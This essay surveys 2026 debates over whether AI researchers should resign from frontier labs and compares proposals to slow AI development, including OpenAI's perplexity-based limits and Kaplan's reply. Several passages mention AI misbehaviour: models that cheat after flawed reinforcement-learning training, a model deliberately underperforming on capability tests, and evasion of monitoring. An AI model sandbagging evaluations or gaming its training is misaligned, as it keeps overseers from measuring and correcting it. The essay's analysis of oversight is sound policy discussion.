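Bengio is trying to persuade researchers to leave and also to recruit them to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He says it needs people, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He clearly has an interest in researchers leaving, but LawZero also gives them somewhere to go, which makes them more likely to leave. However, it will do little to restrain a model that OpenAI or Anthropic trains next year.

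The case for staying is that somebody inside the company has to test its models, read their transcripts and object when something looks wrong. In *AI 2027* the slowdown happens only because an internal safety team finds evidence of misalignment and somebody leaks its memo. If everyone who would have objected has resigned, the company faces less resistance and is more dangerous. Outside evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them, so they can't fully replace these people. Hubinger's post was news because he still worked at Anthropic.

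Turner answers this argument by asking, "What steering?" He thinks the Pentagon contract may have been the clearest red line Google's AI project will ever face, yet all the concerned people in a position to influence it failed to obtain a single binding term. Worse, he argues, when people who have pledged never to support autonomous weapons stay on after such a deal, they teach everyone that their pledges mean nothing. Dean, who had signed such a pledge in 2018, left Google by early August. Turner welcomed his departure but noted that no public information connects it to the contract.

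Yet Turner's account contains some evidence that employees who stay have influence they would lose by resigning. The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials became warier of Google partly because its researchers had signed the brief for Anthropic. Google's ethics review also seems to have led it to stop bidding for a drone contract.

Turner thought that losing 100 ordinary research engineers would hardly affect Google, but that a few people it couldn't replace might change the company's position by being ready to leave. Their influence comes from the threat to resign, and they lose it once they have left. This suggests a middle course, in which staff agree on what would make them resign and tell the company in advance. Coxon's statement is closer to this than to Bengio's letter. Coxon asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for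 different conditions", and he didn't tell them to resign.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. At METR he can use what he learned at Anthropic without working for the company.

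Whether a researcher should resign depends partly on their job. A pretraining researcher who stays makes the models stronger, whatever else they do with their influence, so the case for leaving is stronger for Coxon's old colleagues than for Hubinger's. It also depends on how soon AI could replace them. Coxon told the council that towards the end of his time at Anthropic he had been trying to "automate" himself. The closer the companies come to automating their researchers, the less they will need them, and the less a threat to resign will matter. A researcher who expects AGI in the 2040s has time to stay for years and build up influence, but one who expects AI to take over the research in 2027 has perhaps a year in which threatening to resign would still concern the company.

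## Proposals to slow down together

In the second half of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, several outside forecasters and two members of Congress proposed ways for the industry to slow down together. They mostly agreed that no company would slow down alone. In the race model, a careful company that steps aside for a careless one gains nothing and may make things worse.

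Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. AI might be safer if everyone slowed down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals. Whether the comparison fits affects what kind of deal could work. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing even if its rivals slow down, so only penalties can hold a deal together. A company that would prefer to slow down if its rivals did needs only proof that they have, which inspectors could provide. The companies' own proposals mostly offer inspection without penalties, so they depend on the companies sincerely preferring a shared slowdown.

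### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

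The AI workers who signed the open letter wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They didn't propose a limit or a date. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI said in a statement that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

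The letter sets no limits, so a company could support it and speed up the next day. Its value lies in preparation, because nobody can negotiate a verified slowdown in a month if the methods of verification don't exist. Mowshowitz argues that without this groundwork, governments will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey endorsed the letter a week later and went further than the signatories by calling for mandatory rules (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026).

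### Amodei's three steps

By September some of the same people wanted to slow down immediately. On 6 September Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, arguing that work on alignment and monitoring was too far behind for companies to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to Mink in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. OpenAI cited the essay when it called for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop".

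Within days, Amodei also wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps, which don't have to happen in order. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

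Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and that outsiders would confirm they had. He wrote that progress would still seem fast. An evaluator working inside a company can find out whether it ran a test, but whether it took adequate time is a matter of opinion until somebody says how long is adequate, and Amodei gave no figure. Anthropic also committed only itself, and only to the first step.

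The plan needs the help of the US government, which chose a less demanding approach. On 29 September, six AI companies signed the White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

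At the end of November Amodei asked for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The speed limit is the most important addition, because a law would bind even companies that don't want to slow down. He still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

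### Cutting research from half to a tenth

Kokotajlo told the Senate on 30 September that, according to recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development. He wants the US government to intervene and suggested reducing that share to, for example, 10%. The companies could use the freed chips to serve customers, do safety research and lower their prices. This is attractive because no chips would stand idle and the companies might even earn more in the short run.

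Cotra's square-root formula gives a rough idea of the effect. If a company keeps the same labour but has a fifth of the computing power for research, its algorithms improve at 1 ÷ √5, or about 45%, of their previous speed. METR's estimates implied that AI had made Anthropic's algorithms improve 2 to 2.4 times as fast as normal, so the cut would roughly cancel that speedup. The real effect could well be larger, because AIs that do research also run on chips, so the cut would reduce labour too.

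But a limit set as a share of a company's computing power allows more computing as the total grows. If a company doubled its computing power every year, 10% of the total would match today's 50% after about two years and four months. A lasting slowdown would need a share that keeps shrinking, or a limit on the amount of computing power itself.

Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as research. A training run can both improve today's product and teach the company how to build the next model, and a company under a quota would be tempted to call all of it product work. Kokotajlo offered a second check that doesn't depend on labels. If the companies are really pacing the frontier, he said, the trend lines for progress towards automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI "will bend downwards". People who suspect the companies of talking about safety to win friendly regulation can use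 those trends to test their suspicion.

This test is good but slow. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic looking for a doubling in speed, and reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. A halving would be about as hard to detect. The trend lines could also bend because researchers ran out of good ideas, so a bend alone would not show that the companies had held back.

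Kokotajlo also asked for far more transparency. METR had been able to examine only one of several incidents at OpenAI, and he compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park while the owners refuse to discuss the other dinosaur escapes. Both of his requests were for action by the US government alone. *How to pace the US frontier*, which Lifland, Halstead and three co-authors had published on 5 August, also covered only domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project described the paper's proposals as tentative. The advantage of domestic rules is that one legislature can pass them and one government can inspect all the leading companies, but they don't restrain companies in China.

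### AI 2040: Plan A

The same group, AI Futures Project, had already described what it would like to happen if China cooperated. *AI 2040*, published on 9 July, is a detailed scenario like *AI 2027*, but the group presents it as a recommendation and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. They make a verified deal to prevent runaway, automated AI research and spend the decade solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping their decisions reversible.

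Even this is slow only by the standards of the field. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work.

The deal leaves the world's declared data centres running under inspection, which limits what either side could gain by cheating. Suppose one side hides 100,000 chips from the inspectors. If the declared data centres hold 10 million, the hidden project has 1% as much computing power as they do and will struggle to get ahead of them. If the two governments had instead destroyed the world's AI chips, a project with the same 100,000 hidden chips might be the most powerful on Earth.

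Improvements to algorithms are harder to inspect than chips. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far fewer (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). People had generally assumed that they took more. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would therefore have to set the cap lower than outsiders would have guessed, and keep lowering it as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run of fixed size could, after two years, achieve what had previously taken nine times as many operations.

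Plan A also requires two rival governments to keep their word for ten years, through several American elections, and it would upset a lot of shareholders. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

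The bill's main strength is that it doesn't depend on companies agreeing to anything. Its list of precursors is harder to get right. A ban on superintelligence alone would come too late, so the law also has to ban earlier traits, but the earlier the trait, the more likely that products already on sale have it. The magazine Reason made this objection in the title of its November 2026 article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. It also reported that Casar now calls a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

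Casar's proposal is surprisingly close to Amodei's speed limit, given that Casar has spent much of the autumn criticising AI companies. Both would need a legal line between AI that helps with research and AI that does it. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, so the companies are already partway from the first to the second. A ban on *full* recursive self-improvement would be easier to define, but it probably wouldn't apply to a company until very late in that transition.

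Newsweek reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

All these plans need an agreed measure of how capable a model is. Pachocki proposed one on 22 November, and Altman and Brockman made it part of a company policy on 30 November.

Perplexity comes from the probabilities a model gives to each word fragment that might come next. Suppose a model reads four fragments of code, and it had given the ones that appeared probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, about 1.39. A model that gave each of the four fragments a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of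 1 and a loss of 0.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A small drop in loss evidently goes with a very large gain in capability.

Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each limit until they reach a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes perplexity as the shared metric. Loss keeps falling smoothly after benchmarks saturate, and a company can track it during pretraining, before it has a finished model to contain. Mowshowitz (2026),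 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Pachocki thought the urgency of shared standards outweighed that. Mowshowitz thanked him and thought perplexity was a good candidate for one measure among several.

Altman and Brockman added two principles. The limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company must show it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and they thought every frontier company should be willing to promise the same. They said OpenAI had paused training and testing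 of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal left open where the first limit should be, who would check, and what would happen to a company that ignored it. Where the limit is set matters a great deal. OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February. At that rate, a company at 0.76 would reach a limit of 0.70 in under five months, but would take just over a year to reach a limit of 0.60.

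### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article on 4 December. He called it a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but gave three reasons why loss alone is a poor limit.

It misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index, the one METR used. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

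| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, mainly by training the model to reason. o3 scored 22 points higher, which is about a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's pace before late 2025. A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

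A company could also cheat by making its model look worse than it is, which is far easier than making it look better, the usual aim of gaming a benchmark. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that a company can change its training in ways that raise the loss while barely harming the finished model. The way a model divides up text also affects its average loss. If a model cuts a line of code into ten fragments with an average loss of 0.8, the total loss for the line is 8. A model that predicts the line equally well but cuts it into eight longer fragments has an average loss of 1.0. Measuring loss per character would prevent this trick, but there are others.

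Kaplan's last reason is the most serious. If companies are barred from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. A badly designed limit could therefore push the industry towards training that can teach models to cheat.

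Instead of loss alone, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so they disagree less than it sounds. However, a company or a sufficiently devious model can deliberately do badly on a capability test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's account of its latest tests, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

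Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of the measure either. The curve Kaplan published ends with an unreleased model from November whose loss is far below its predecessors', so a common limit on loss might have restrained Anthropic quite soon. But his main examples are OpenAI's models, and anyone can check that o3 was better than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't yet set a common limit on loss, because each measures it on its own private code. OpenAI's 0.76 isn't equivalent to 0.76 at Anthropic, and only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. An outside body could solve this by keeping a secret collection of new text and testing every company's models on it. Kaplan's post includes a role for embedded evaluators, but neither OpenAI essay names an outside checker.

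The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who must act | What it limits | How outsiders would check | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | US government, then others | Nothing yet | It asks for the tools to do so | Governments do nothing |
| Amodei's steps | Companies in democracies, then all governments | Rate of unchecked progress, without a figure | Embedded evaluators | No agreement on how much time is adequate |
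| Kokotajlo's cut | US government | Share of computing power that goes to AI research | Records of chip use, then trend lines | Relabelling, or growth in total computing power |
| Plan A | US and Chinese governments | Runaway automated research | Inspection of chips and data centres | Secret research, or a government that changes its mind |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress | Superintelligence and its precursors | Probably the new department | Vague definitions, or work that moves abroad |
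| OpenAI's limits | Frontier companies | Pretraining loss and other measures | Nobody named | A switch to reinforcement learning |

### China

The most common objection is that China would not slow down. If American companies slowed to half speed and Chinese companies matched the Americans' old pace, the American lead would shrink by half a month every month. At that rate, the seven-month lead that the AI Futures Project estimated in August would last 14 months. That would give some time to work on alignment, though much less than the ten years in Plan A.

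It might last longer in practice, because part of China's progress comes from copying. If American companies released fewer strong models, their imitators would have less to copy. Amodei has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He wants to maintain the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China while the United States talks to Beijing about safety. These two aims conflict to some extent, because denying China the chips gives it less reason to trust the people who want it to slow down.

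Others want a deal like the nuclear arms treaties, with limits and inspections on both sides. So far the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is a much smaller step than letting inspectors into data centres, but it could give each country information about accidents that it would probably need in order to negotiate about them.

### Competition law

American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they make. If the leading companies jointly decided to build weaker models, or to release them later, a court might treat them as a cartel, whatever their motives. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised this problem in June, after Anthropic floated the idea of a coordinated, verified pause. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

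Congress could remove the obstacle by imposing the limits itself or by exempting safety agreements. The companies could also act separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones each company would adopt on its own, which may be legally safer than a contract. It is also weaker, because a company can drop a promise it made only to itself, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

### Who gains from a slowdown

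Leading companies may like limits because limits would protect their lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, and to Amodei in particular. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to regulate it, and that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

How far a limit protects the leader depends on its form. If a speed limit lets every company gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and all of them do, one that is 10 points behind the leader stays 10 points behind. A ceiling stops the leader first, so the others can catch up. The suspicion that limits protect the leader therefore fits Amodei's speed limit better than OpenAI's thresholds, at least until the leader shows enough safeguards to pass the next threshold. Heavy reporting duties can also favour big companies, which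 have the lawyers to handle them, but a law can exempt small developers.

Karpf's objection is a good reason for governments to set the limits and for outsiders to measure compliance, but it is a weak argument against having limits at all, because the current race also benefits the companies that are winning it.

### Whether any company has slowed

No company has measurably slowed so far. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. That assessment ended six weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic's unreleased November model scores well above the best model it sells. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February as before.

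On 30 September Kokotajlo told the Senate that the companies "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet". The figures published since then all point towards faster progress, so by his test the companies are speeding up. OpenAI did pause some of its work in July and September, and it might have gone even faster without those pauses. Most of the proposals are also only a few months old, so the figures might not yet show it if a company began to slow down in October.
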